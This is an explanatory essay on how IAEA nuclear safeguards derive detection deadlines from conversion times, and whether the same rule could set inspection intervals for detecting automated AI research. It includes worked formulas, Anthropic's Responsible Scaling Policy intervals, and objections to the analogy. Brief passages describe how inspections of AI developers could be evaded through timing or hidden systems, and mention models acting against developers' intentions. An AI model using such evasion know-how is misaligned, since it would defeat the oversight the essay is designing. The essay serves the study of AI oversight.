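# Nuclear safeguards deadlines as a model for detecting automated AI research

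## How nuclear inspectors set deadlines for detection

Nuclear safeguards are the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. Inspectors count, weigh and sample the material at reactors, fuel plants and stores, and compare their results with the state's reports. The agency has estimated how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a weapon, and it plans its visits so that inspectors would notice missing material within roughly that time. The deadline is one month for material that is nearly ready for a weapon and one year for material that would first need a long industrial process.

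People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar question. Developers now use AI systems for part of the work of building better ones. If machines took over most of that work, progress could become too fast for anyone to check, and an outside authority would want to know before progress reached that point. One way to decide how soon it must know is to copy the nuclear rule, which is to estimate how long the dangerous process takes and set the detection deadline accordingly. Judging this approach requires understanding how the nuclear deadlines were set, including the parts that rest more on convention than on physics.

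### The aim in the model agreement

The duty to accept inspection comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Member states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The treaty left the details to agreements between each state and the agency. A committee open to every IAEA member negotiated a model text for these agreements between April 1970 and March 1971, according to *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019), a textbook from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. The agency's Board of Governors adopted the model in April 1971, and nearly all agreements concluded under the treaty since then follow it closely. Specialists call the model by its document number,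 INFCIRC/153.

The deadlines come from paragraph 28 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, published as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). It defines the objective of safeguards as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". Diversion means that the state itself takes material out of peaceful use, so the inspectors' adversary is a government that has its own laboratories and controls the site.

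The drafters also covered material that a state takes for "purposes unknown". Rosenthal and colleagues explain that the agency therefore need not show why material is missing, or where it went, before it acts. It may even report to the Board that it cannot verify that no material has been diverted, for instance because a state has refused its inspectors access.

According to *IAEA Safeguards: Aims, Limitations, Achievements* (IAEA, 1983), the chief value of safeguards is the evidence they give that a state is keeping its promises, which eases tension between countries. The IAEA called deterrence a subsidiary purpose. For deterrence to work, the risk of detection should be high enough that a government set on getting weapons would prefer another route, such as openly leaving the treaty on three months' notice, which would alert other countries. The agency added that a government may see no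 meaningful risk in detection if it expects no effective sanctions to follow. In the latest edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) calls the level of deterrence essentially non-quantifiable, though it expects deterrence to grow with its ability to detect. Planners therefore work on detection, which they can influence and to some extent measure.

Paragraph 29 of the model agreement makes material accountancy the measure of fundamental importance, with seals and cameras ("containment and surveillance") in support. A plant keeps accounts of its uranium or plutonium much as a bank keeps accounts of money, and inspectors check the accounts against the material. But the agreement doesn't define "timely" or "significant" in numbers, which inspectors need to set a schedule.

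### Four numbers for planning inspections

The task of supplying these values went to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of technical experts that advises the IAEA. According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the panel considered the problem for several years and identified four quantities that needed a value, namely the significant quantity, the detection time, the detection probability and the false alarm probability. In 1977 it sent its estimates to the agency's Director of Safeguards. It described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the agency accepted them on those terms. The provisional estimates later went into the agency's glossary and have lasted a long time.

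A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making one nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg for plutonium. For uranium, only the fissile isotope uranium-235 is counted. The figure is 25 kg of that isotope in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, and 75 kg in low enriched uranium, the ordinary fuel of power reactors. The IAEA had no weapons experience, so it relied on a 1967 United Nations report, according to Rosenthal and colleagues. The model agreement refers only to "significant quantities", and the agency made the policy choice to base the unit on a state's first weapon.

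The values include an allowance for material lost in processing, so they differ from critical masses (the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction). Critics have long thought the values too high. Cochran, who had made the case in earlier work for the Natural Resources Defense Council, wanted the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium cut by a factor of about eight. Rosenthal and colleagues concede that a weapon can be made with less than one significant quantity, but they say that inspectors use the figure for planning, such as deciding how many items to measure, and would not overlook a smaller loss.

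The false alarm probability is the chance that a statistical test indicates missing material when none is missing. Because no scale or assay is exact, a test sensitive enough to catch real losses will sometimes indicate one that didn't happen. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary (IAEA, 2002) gives 0.05 or less as the usual setting. At 0.05, an agency that ran 20 independent tests a year at plants with no missing material should expect about one false alarm a year, which inspectors would have to investigate as if it were real. A lower setting would give them fewer false alarms to investigate, but they would miss more real losses.

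Detection probability is the chance that inspectors notice a diversion that has in fact occurred. The agency works with two levels, 90 per cent ("high") and 20 per cent ("low"), and uses them to decide how many items to check. An invented store shows what the levels mean in labour. Suppose that the store holds 100 identical cans, each with 1 kg of plutonium, and that the state has replaced eight of them with dummies. Inspectors pick cans at random, and a check always exposes a dummy. The chance that *n* checks miss all eight dummies is

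C(92, *n*) / C(100, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways of choosing *b* cans out of *a*. With three checks, the inspectors have about a 22 per cent chance of finding at least one dummy. They need 25 checks to pass 90 per cent.

Rosenthal and colleagues observe that nothing outside the inspection system determines the right detection probability. The properties of weapons and industrial processes help determine how much material a state needs and how long the work takes. But the risk of exposure that would deter a government depends on how well it thinks its concealment would work, what it expects to happen if caught, and its domestic politics. The agency therefore chooses a probability and accepts that the choice is arbitrary. It has not been able to quantify the performance of cameras and other surveillance at all.

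### From conversion time to a deadline

The fourth number, detection time, is the maximum time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. SAGSI and the agency based it on how quickly a state could use what it had taken, a factor outside the inspection system.

The link is the conversion time: the estimated time to turn a given form of nuclear material into the metal components of a weapon, assuming that all other preparations are complete. "All other preparations" is a strong phrase, and the IAEA spells it out in three assumptions:

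- the state already has every facility that it needs for the conversion, if necessary in secret;
- it has tested its processes, for example by making dummy parts from a substitute material;
- it has built, assembled and tested the non-nuclear parts of the weapon.

The agency assumes that a government has prepared everything else in advance and needs only the material. It also leaves out the time needed to transport the material to the conversion plant, assemble the weapon, and do anything afterwards. Both choices shorten the estimate. A real government would probably take longer, perhaps much longer, but the agency chose not to rely on that. Rosenthal and colleagues note that planners made these assumptions about every state, whatever the evidence suggested. They treated a country as able to separate plutonium from spent fuel even if it had declared no plant for doing so.

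The IAEA holds that in a state of that kind, the detection time should roughly match the conversion time. It uses this principle to set its timeliness goals, which are targets for how soon it should detect the diversion of a significant quantity of each type of material. The conversion times below are the same in the 2001 and 2022 glossaries, and the goals come from the 2001 edition.

| Form of the material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
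|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Pure compounds and unirradiated mixtures, such as plutonium oxide or fresh mixed-oxide fuel | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low enriched uranium (also natural uranium and thorium) | 3–12 months | One year |

The times increase with the number of steps remaining. Metal needs only shaping. Irradiated fuel, which has been inside a reactor, is intensely radioactive, and a state would first have to move it and chemically extract its plutonium. Low enriched uranium would need further enrichment. Rosenthal and colleagues call the figures very rough estimates at best.

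The goals are rounder numbers than the estimated conversion times, and each is at or above the top of its range. In the first two rows the goal is above the range, so critics such as Cochran object that a month is longer than the conversion time it should match.

The one-year detection goal for low enriched uranium dates, according to Rosenthal and colleagues, from a period when most enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion. Diffusion plants are very large and hold a great deal of material at any moment, so an operator could not have switched one to weapon-grade output quickly, if at all. Gas centrifuges have since replaced diffusion in much of the industry, and a centrifuge plant can switch quickly. Rosenthal and colleagues judge that a goal chosen today with centrifuges in mind would be much shorter than one year, but the 2001 glossary still listed one year. If a deadline is based on the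 speed of a process, someone has to revise it when the process speeds up.

Timeliness goals are expensive because they determine how often inspectors travel. In the worst case, someone diverts spent fuel from a reactor's pond the day after a visit, and inspectors can't discover it until the next one. Keeping that wait within three months requires four visits a year. With a one-year goal, a single annual visit might be enough, because little material moves in or out of a power reactor. By the same reasoning, fresh plutonium requires monthly visits. The agency therefore uses its estimate of how long the chemistry and metalwork would take to schedule visits, and uses that schedule to work out how many inspectors it needs.

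At first the agency used the same goals for all states with comprehensive agreements. This made training simple and results easy to compare, and it met a political need, since the agency may not discriminate between its members. It later allowed exceptions. In 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. Longer goals may apply to a state with such a protocol in force if the agency has concluded that the state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

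The IAEA has also changed its definition of detection time. In its latest glossary, it describes detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step in an "acquisition path", the sequence of steps a particular state could take to obtain material for a weapon. The agency now plans more by country and less by type of plant. It still uses conversion time, but it also assesses which paths are technically plausible for each state.

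### Abrupt and protracted diversion

A government could take 8 kg of plutonium all at once or a little at a time. The IAEA calls a diversion abrupt when a significant quantity or more disappears in less than one material balance period, which is the interval between two full stocktakings at a plant. It calls a diversion protracted when the same amount goes in small removals over the whole period. In the 2022 edition, the IAEA adds that a single removal of less than a significant quantity may also count as abrupt if it makes up a large share of the stock.

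Inspectors look for the two in different ways. Against abrupt diversion they make interim visits, at the rhythm that the timeliness goals dictate, and check that the declared items are still there. Against protracted diversion they rely mainly on the material balance, which they draw up when the period closes:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

With perfect measurement and no loss, the result would be zero. Suppose a plant opens the period with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 38 kg and closes with 94 kg. Then 8 kg are unaccounted for, and someone has to explain the gap. In practice the result is rarely zero, because plutonium in powders, solutions and waste is hard to measure, so inspectors have to judge whether the gap is larger than measurement error would produce. Someone could exploit this uncertainty by removing plutonium slowly.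 Over a one-year balance period, 8 kg comes to about 22 grams a day.

The IAEA applies the timeliness component of its inspection goal only to abrupt diversion, so the one-month deadline does not mean that inspectors will detect every diversion within a month. Protracted diversion falls under the quantity component, which the IAEA assesses over the balance period, however long that is. The rule that ties detection time to conversion time therefore applies fully when inspectors are looking for a sudden, large change.

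### Eight kilograms of plutonium oxide

The store of 100 cans can illustrate one diversion from beginning to end. In this example, each can holds 1 kg of plutonium in the form of oxide, a pure compound.

On day 0 inspectors verify the store and leave. On day 1 the state removes eight cans and replaces them with dummies. This is an abrupt diversion because the state takes one significant quantity in a single action. The IAEA assumes that a conversion plant and the rest of the weapon are ready and that the staff have practised. The conversion time for pure compounds is one to three weeks, and the IAEA places pure plutonium compounds towards the lower end of that range. Excluding transport, as the definition does, the state could have the metal components by about day 8, or by about day 22 if conversion takes the full three weeks.

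The timeliness goal for this material is one month, so the next visit falls on about day 30. The inspectors pick 25 cans at random and have a 91 per cent chance of drawing at least one dummy. If they draw one, they have what the agency calls an anomaly. They must first try to explain it, since labelling mistakes and faulty instruments are far more common than diverted material. If they find no innocent explanation, the matter goes to the Director General and then to the Board of Governors. If they draw only genuine cans, they can try again a month later with a fresh random sample. This raises their chance of having found a dummy by the second visit to about 99 per cent, but that visit comes after the one-month goal has passed.

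In this case the inspectors have met their target, because they found the diversion about 29 days after it happened. The state may nonetheless have had its metal parts for one to three weeks, though it may not yet have a finished weapon, since the conversion time excludes assembly. The deadline also includes no time for the Board to meet, for other governments to agree on a reaction, or for the reaction to take effect. Rosenthal and colleagues see the agency's job as sounding the alarm and leave enforcement to the United Nations Security Council. The deadline can still make a government expect exposure at about the time it has the parts, so that it has to decide whether the attempt is worth being exposed.

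If the same 8 kg had been metal, the deadline would still have been a month. If it had been in spent fuel, the deadline would have been three months, and the state would have needed one to three months for the work.

### The question for AI research

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of developing AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide that work into stages: generating and ranking research ideas, designing experiments (including writing code and gathering data), running the experiments, and analysing the results. Automation ranges from a human researcher asking an AI system for hypotheses and doing the rest to teams of artificial researchers carrying out every stage. The work includes research into safety and security as well as capabilities.

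The worry about speed rests on a feedback loop in which AI systems find software improvements, the improvements yield more capable AI systems, and these find further improvements. Chan and colleagues point out that a developer could run many copies of an automated researcher in parallel, day and night, for as long as it had the computing power. They find at least some acceleration plausible, but note that the evidence for the more dramatic versions is limited, and that a shortage of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into real organisations could damp the effect.

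Dangerous acceleration is AI progress, driven by the automation of AI research, that is too fast for safety work and oversight to keep up with. Faster progress is not dangerous in itself, and it would also bring benefits sooner. A paper by Chan and colleagues describes several ways safety work and oversight could fall behind. Safety is harder to measure than capability, so it may be harder to automate. Institutions often need years to understand a new technology and respond to it, and they may not speed up when research does. Automated researchers would also produce more code, experiments and decisions to review, while a company might employ fewer people to review them. The paper defines the resulting "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that the research process needs and the oversight that it gets. Automation could also narrow the gap, for example by supplying better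 monitoring tools or by freeing researchers' time for checking. The threshold at which progress becomes too fast is hard to determine.

In an AI version of the nuclear rule, a specified, observable level of research automation would replace the diversion of 8 kg of plutonium, and dangerous acceleration would replace the finished metal components. The time between them, the time to dangerous acceleration, would correspond to the conversion time. An overseer, whether a regulator, an international agency or a body inside the company, would estimate that time and require notice of the change early enough to act. The detection lag is the time between a change in research automation and the moment the responsible overseer learns of it. The response time runs from that moment until an effective action, such as a pause.

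As SAGSI's list shows, an overseer would need more than a deadline. It would also have to decide how large a change counts as significant, what chance of missing it is tolerable, how many false alarms it could investigate, and whether it was looking for abrupt or protracted change. A company might hand a whole line of research to machines in one month, or it might raise their share of the work by a few per cent at a time. The nuclear system has no one-month deadline for detecting gradual change, only a yearly stocktaking at best.

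Deadlines for detecting AI research automation could perhaps be based on an estimate of the time before AI progress becomes dangerously fast, as nuclear deadlines are based on conversion times. Several authors have proposed parts of such a plan, but nobody appears to have published a complete one. There are arguments for setting deadlines this way, but also objections that software is too different from plutonium for the comparison to hold and that nobody can estimate the interval well enough. An alternative is to slow the automation or require approval before each step, so that less depends on detecting it in time.

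## The case for deriving AI deadlines from the time to dangerous acceleration

Any deadline for detecting automated AI research contains an assumption about how much time there is to act. Suppose a regulator checks a developer every 180 days because its staff can manage two visits a year. It then needs 14 days to process a finding and 30 days to bring about a pause. In the worst case, 224 days pass between a change in the developer's research and the pause. The regulator is therefore assuming that dangerous acceleration will take at least 224 days to arrive, even if nobody there has tried to estimate that time. The argument for following the nuclear model is that the regulator should estimate it openly and calculate the deadline from the estimate.

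An overseer that derives its deadline from the time to dangerous acceleration can defend it. If a developer complains that inspections come too often, the overseer can show the estimate behind them, and the developer can reply with evidence that its research would take longer to become dangerous. Neither could argue this way about an interval picked to suit the calendar. The IAEA had published both its one-month deadline for plutonium and the shorter conversion time, so Cochran could object that the deadline is too long. An outsider who saw only the inspection schedule could not have identified the shortfall.

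A derived deadline is also easier to revise, because a change in the estimate shows that the deadline is out of date. Centrifuges, for example, made the one-year goal for low enriched uranium look too long. The goal outlasted the change in technology, though, so a sound derivation doesn't guarantee that anyone will update the deadline. That depends largely on who has the power to change it. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the IAEA could adopt some improvements by majority vote, while those that each state had to ratify took years longer. An AI agreement could therefore state the rule for deriving the deadline and let a technical panel set the number of days, much as the nuclear model agreement left "timely" undefined.

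The overseer wouldn't need an exact estimate. It could follow the IAEA's cautious approach by assuming a well-prepared developer and using the short end of the range. Critics doubt that anyone can estimate even the short end, but an overseer that made no estimate would still have to choose an interval, and that choice would assume something about how soon dangerous acceleration could happen.

### Nuclear methods that could carry over

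Baker studied verification under three kinds of nuclear agreement: non-proliferation treaties, limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and test bans. The aim was to find lessons for verifying agreements on AI, in particular on training models with thousands of specialised chips. Baker concludes that with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that states managed in the nuclear case. Developers would need affordable ways to prove that their hardware complied without exposing their secrets, and governments would need to start with a limited inspection system that they could strengthen later.

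Baker describes a hypothetical scheme with many methods that would be familiar to a nuclear inspector. States declare where their most advanced AI chips are, and each chip has a unique identifier. Inspectors choose identifiers at random and ask the operator to produce the matching chips. They use cameras to detect removals between visits, and carry out many inspections at short notice and at random times.

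On timeliness, Baker describes the IAEA's rule and argues that states must be able to catch violators of an AI agreement quickly, but doesn't propose a deadline for doing so. The nearest thing to one is a term in a formula for the cost of checking chips:

chips to examine per year = *F* × ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *M*/*N*).

Here *N* is the total number of chips, *M* is the number a serious violation would need, *p* is the desired chance of detection, and *F* is the number of rounds of checks per year. As with the cans of plutonium, the formula comes from the chance that every check misses, which is (1 − *M*/*N*)ⁿ for *n* checks. Setting that chance equal to 1 − *p* and solving for *n* gives the number of checks in each round.

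Baker assumes 2.5 billion chips, a violation that needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year, and a 90 per cent chance of detection. Inspectors would then need to make between 58,000 and 580,000 examinations a year. These totals assume that *F* is 1, which means one round of checks during the year that the violation takes. That frequency matches the nuclear rule, although Baker presents the calculation as a cost estimate. If 100,000 chips could do the same harm in three months, inspectors would need four rounds a year, and their total would rise from 58,000 to about 230,000. The total would stay at 58,000 if the violator needed four times as many chips to finish in a quarter of the time, because random checks are more likely to find a larger violation.

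Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, takes no position on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI. Krawec instead goes through 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states, looks for an AI equivalent of each, and considers how feasible it would be. Three of them show the range:

- A public database of news, research papers, company announcements and shipping records, modelled on the IAEA's own collection of open sources, rates as highly feasible because researchers could build it without anyone's permission.
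- Voluntary reports by developers, for example on incidents and outside audits, get a medium rating because they depend on the companies' willingness.
- Confidential inventories of all the hardware in a data centre get a low one, since they would require an authority with the power to demand them.

Krawec discusses time mainly as how soon somebody could introduce a tool, and sets no detection time for these three. The discussion of voluntary reporting comes closest to setting one. Under an additional protocol, a state must report once a year, but it may choose to report monthly or quarterly, and the agency can then follow up sooner.

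Krawec's account of the open-source database also shows why fast collection isn't enough. The IAEA's system gathers new items twice a day, but analysts then confirm or discard them by hand, and the agency draws conclusions about a state roughly once a year. An AI overseer could receive data from a developer every hour and still learn of a change months late if nobody were assigned to read the data and draw a conclusion. A deadline therefore has to cover both the time between observations and the time people take to process a finding.

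### Calculating the inspection interval

Suppose that inspectors visit a developer at regular intervals and always notice a specified change, such as the developer starting to hand most of its experiments to AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision). In the worst case, the change comes just after a visit, and a full interval passes before anyone sees it. The inspectors then need time to analyse what they found and report it to the overseer. The overseer in turn needs time to bring about a pause. All of this has to happen before progress becomes too fast to control:

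inspection interval + reporting lag + response time ≤ time to dangerous acceleration.

The longest possible detection lag is the interval plus the reporting lag. The nuclear deadlines include no response time, but a government caught with its metal parts ready still has to assemble a weapon, which gives other states some time to put pressure on it. The AI rule has to include response time because an AI overseer that learned of a change on the day of dangerous acceleration would, by definition, already be unable to keep up.

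Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous acceleration would follow 90 days after the change, reporting takes 14 days, and the response takes 30. That leaves 90 − 14 − 30 = 46 days, so inspections may be at most 46 days apart, or about eight a year. If the overseer copied the IAEA and left out the response time, it would allow 76 days between inspections. The pause could then take effect as late as day 120, a month after it was needed.

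Real inspectors would sometimes miss the change. Suppose each visit has a 50 per cent chance of detecting it. With one visit every 46 days, the overseer can count on only one visit in time, so it would miss the change half the time. Four evenly spaced visits in the same 46 days would raise the chance of detection to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent, if the result of each visit is independent of the others.

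A fixed timetable has a weakness, however, because a developer that knew the dates could run its agents on the other days. Inspectors can prevent this by arriving at random. Suppose that they come once every 30 days on average and that a visit is equally likely on any day, whatever happened before. Half of the visits succeed, so successful visits come once every 60 days on average. The chance of at least one success within 46 days is

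1 − exp(−0.5 × 46/30) ≈ 54 per cent.

To reach 90 per cent, the inspectors would have to visit about once every 10 days. That is slightly more often than with a fixed timetable, because random visits sometimes leave long gaps.

An overseer can use the same formula to compare ways of spending its money. The table below shows how often inspectors would have to visit to have a 90 per cent chance of detection if one feature of the example changed.

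| Change to the example | Days left for detection | Average gap between visits | Visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 10 days | 37 |
| Each visit has a 90 per cent chance of success | 46 | 18 days | 20 |
| The response takes 10 days instead of 30 | 66 | 14 days | 25 |
| Dangerous acceleration takes 60 days instead of 90 | 16 | 3.5 days | 105 |

In this example, better inspections would save 17 visits a year, and a faster response would save 12. An overseer could weigh those savings against what it would take to train inspectors or agree on emergency powers in advance. It could also estimate how many sites it could cover. According to Baker, the IAEA made about 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020. At 37 visits per site, that many inspections would cover fewer than 80 sites. That would be more than enough for the offices of the leading AI developers, but not for the 100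 to 1,000 large data centres in estimates Baker cites. However, far fewer of those data centres would hold the most advanced AI chips.

The result is sensitive to the estimate. In the last row, the time available falls by a third and the number of visits almost triples, because reporting and response still take 44 days. If dangerous acceleration took 44 days or less, no number of visits would be enough. The overseer would have to shorten its own procedures or control the research before the change happened.

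The formula is also somewhat optimistic because it treats each visit as an independent chance of detection. If the developer ran its agents on a system the inspectors didn't know about, all 37 visits could fail for the same reason. Baker found the same limit in the nuclear case, where inspectors under the standard agreements repeatedly missed secret plants that they had no way to look for. An overseer would need other sources, such as whistleblowers or purchasing records, to find hidden systems.

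### Shorter deadlines for better-equipped developers

An AI overseer could set deadlines for developers as the IAEA does for materials, based on how many steps remain. To automate its research, a developer needs models that are good enough for the work, computing power to run many copies of them, and agents that can work together reliably in its own systems. The more of these it has, the less time an overseer would have.

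The categories and times below are illustrative. The times run from the day the developer begins to hand the rest of its research over to AI. The last column subtracts 44 days for reporting and response, assuming that every inspection succeeds.

| What the developer has | What it still has to do | Time to dangerous acceleration | Longest interval between inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable models, computing power and agents that already do much of the research | Extend the agents to the remaining work | 60 days | 16 days |
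| Capable models and computing power | Build and test the agents | 90 days | 46 days |
| Capable models only | Obtain computing power, then build the agents | 180 days | 136 days |
| Computing power only | Train or obtain better models, then build the agents | 365 days | 321 days |

Sorting developers into categories would let the overseer concentrate its inspectors on those that could reach dangerous acceleration soonest. A small company with neither capable models nor a large data centre might need no inspections. Without categories, the overseer would have to inspect every developer every 16 days or accept that its inspections would come too late for the most advanced ones.

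The categories would be less stable than the nuclear ones. A state that holds only low enriched uranium needs months to enrich it further. A developer that has capable models but little computing power might rent the missing capacity from a cloud company within days. That would move it from the third row of the table to the second, and an inspector due in four months would arrive too late. The overseer could therefore place each developer in the most advanced category it could reach without anyone noticing. The IAEA made a similar assumption about undeclared plants for separating plutonium. If cloud companies had to report large new contracts, the overseer would learn of the move when it happened and could allow the longer interval.

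Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, manages catastrophic risks under a voluntary framework called the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic would consider the policy's threshold for AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A doubling in the pace of AI progress would also meet the threshold if the automation of research was a plausible cause and further acceleration seemed likely. Anthropic adds that it may be sensible to have earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards. The earlier thresholds would matter most for a detection deadline, because an overseer that waited for the pace to double would start counting only after acceleration was under way.

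### Evaluation intervals in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has used a rule similar to the nuclear one to decide how often to test its models. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set a three-month interval between evaluations and included a sixfold "scaling buffer". A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* tentatively read the buffer as a safety margin, meaning that a model would trigger the warning while it still needed at least six times as much "effective compute" to reach the dangerous level. Effective compute is the computing power that goes into a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

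The second version, from October 2024, combined time and growth. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, another LessWrong post, Anthropic would carry out a new comprehensive assessment if six months had passed, or effective compute had grown more than fourfold, since the last one. The post criticised Anthropic's promise to check these conditions "routinely", because Anthropic didn't say how often, and an interval offers little protection if nobody has to check whether it has ended.

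The advantage of a growth-based trigger over a calendar limit is that the interval shortens automatically when progress speeds up, without anyone having to revise it. In the 2026 policy's illustration, effective compute grows ninefold in a year of normal progress and 81-fold in a year of doubled progress. At the normal pace, a fourfold increase takes ln 4 / ln 9 of a year, or about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would come first. At the doubled pace, it takes less than four months, so the growth trigger would come first.

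Even with growth triggers, faster progress can leave too little time to act, because reporting and response still take a fixed number of days. Suppose a developer combined the sixfold buffer with an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute. If a model entered the buffer just after one evaluation, the next would come when effective compute had grown fourfold, and a further 1.5-fold increase would bring the model to the dangerous level. That last increase takes about 67 days at the normal pace, which is enough for the 44 days of reporting and response in the example, but only about 34 days at the doubled pace. A developer that expected the doubled pace would need a larger buffer or faster reporting and response.

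Anthropic also found the buffer hard to use. In a review of the policy's first year, it reported that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish the sixfold margin, and that its techniques could not confidently predict such a margin. It relied instead on observation and rough predictions. It judged the risk minimal while capabilities improved smoothly, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary.

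The same review explains that Anthropic extended the interval from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The company had completed its latest evaluations three days late, and said the delay had allowed its staff to do better work on bringing out the models' full abilities. The concern about rushed tests is reasonable, because a poor test may miss a dangerous ability. But Anthropic justified the change by the quality of its tests, not by how quickly a model could become dangerous. An overseer with an estimate of that time could have checked whether better tests were worth the longer interval. In the formula for random inspections, doubling the average interval leaves the chance of detection unchanged only if each inspection becomes twice as likely to succeed, which is impossible if an evaluation already catches more than half of all dangerous changes.

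Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version, which took effect in July, ties regular reporting to the calendar, with a "Risk Report" due every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's released models and any model in internal use that Anthropic considers significantly riskier than those in an earlier report, either because of automated research or because the model might act against its developers' intentions. The internal models covered include, at a minimum, any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

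The policy also has a faster procedure, which requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model whose risks it has already analysed in public. This period is about as long as the IAEA's one-month goal for plutonium, but the IAEA counts from the diversion, whether or not anyone has noticed it, while Anthropic counts from its own determination. The 30 days therefore limit the delay in reporting but not the time Anthropic may take to decide that the model is riskier.

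The regular reports would reveal some of what this procedure missed, but slowly. A report may describe the situation as of up to 30 days before it is published, and the next may come six months later. If Anthropic started using a riskier model just after one report's cutoff date, and reached no conclusion about it before the next report, an outside overseer who relied on the reports could wait about seven months to learn of it. Allowing another 30 days for a response brings the total to about eight months. Of the four illustrative times to dangerous acceleration, only the 365 days for a developer without capable models is longer than that.

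## The case that the nuclear rule does not carry over

Researchers have long disagreed about whether nuclear institutions are a useful model for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. The critics mostly object to the general idea of an "IAEA for AI", but several of their points also count against copying the deadline rule. AI research has no unit like the significant quantity and no known conversion time. Automating it breaks no treaty, and anyone who holds a trained model can copy it.

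Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when two technologies differ greatly, because it can supply concepts, help people avoid policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. She adds that these uses need less similarity than a direct transfer of policy would. Copying the nuclear deadline rule would be a direct transfer, so anyone who defends copying it has to answer the critics in detail.

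### No equivalent of eight kilograms

The IAEA can measure its detection deadline from a diversion because it has defined how much material matters. A developer automates research gradually and across many tasks, so it may be impossible to name the day the change became significant. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that a state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and even a crude weapon transforms its position in the world, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance. They concede that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might give its creator a sudden and lasting advantage, but they call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

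When an overseer starts counting depends on the measure chosen, as figures from Anthropic show. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems' share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. But the share of research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision was 26 per cent in August 2026, up from 1 per cent about half a year earlier. An overseer whose trigger was half the approved code would have started counting by May 2026, but would still have been waiting in August if the trigger had been half the research and development work.

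*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found similar doubts about thresholds in interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven of them worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and 20 identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample was small and not random. The interviewers invited 182 people and found 10 of the 25 participants through professional contacts and recommendations, so people who already cared about the subject may have been more likely to take part.

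The participants disagreed about "red lines", which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed. A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk itself. A benchmark score, for example, is easy to check, but a model could reach it without speeding up research, and research could speed up in ways the benchmark doesn't measure. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better, but inspectors would find it much harder to recognise.

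Others worried about timing. One participant said a threshold set too early could hold back useful work and one set too late would be useless. A researcher at a leading company expected any threshold chosen now to look "pretty silly" later, because AI might pass it without much consequence. The "half the code" trigger supports this concern. Developers at Anthropic have passed it, yet Chan, Winter and colleagues judge that productivity gains from automation have not reached the level needed for an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress would take months or less. They add that newer systems are probably approaching that level.

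Defenders of the nuclear model can reply that a threshold may be useful even if the danger rises gradually. Driving gets more dangerous as speed increases, but a speed limit still gives drivers and police a clear rule. The significant quantity is also partly a convention, since the IAEA chose to base it on a state's first weapon. One former employee of a leading AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", a description that fits both speed limits and the significant quantity.

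This reply shows that an overseer could choose a threshold, but not where to set it. Authorities can check speed limits against accident records, and the IAEA could draw on what was known about weapons. Nobody has a record of AI research that became too fast to oversee. Any threshold for AI research would therefore rest on a judgement about what is likely to happen after it is crossed, and how soon.

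### An interval nobody has observed

When SAGSI estimated the nuclear conversion times in 1977, several states had already made plutonium into weapon components. The estimates were rough, but their ranges were fairly narrow. The widest, for low enriched uranium, was three to twelve months. No developer has yet gone from a specified level of research automation to dangerous acceleration, so nobody has been able to time that process. Researchers have modelled it, but Chan, Winter and colleagues say the size and duration of any speed-up remain uncertain.

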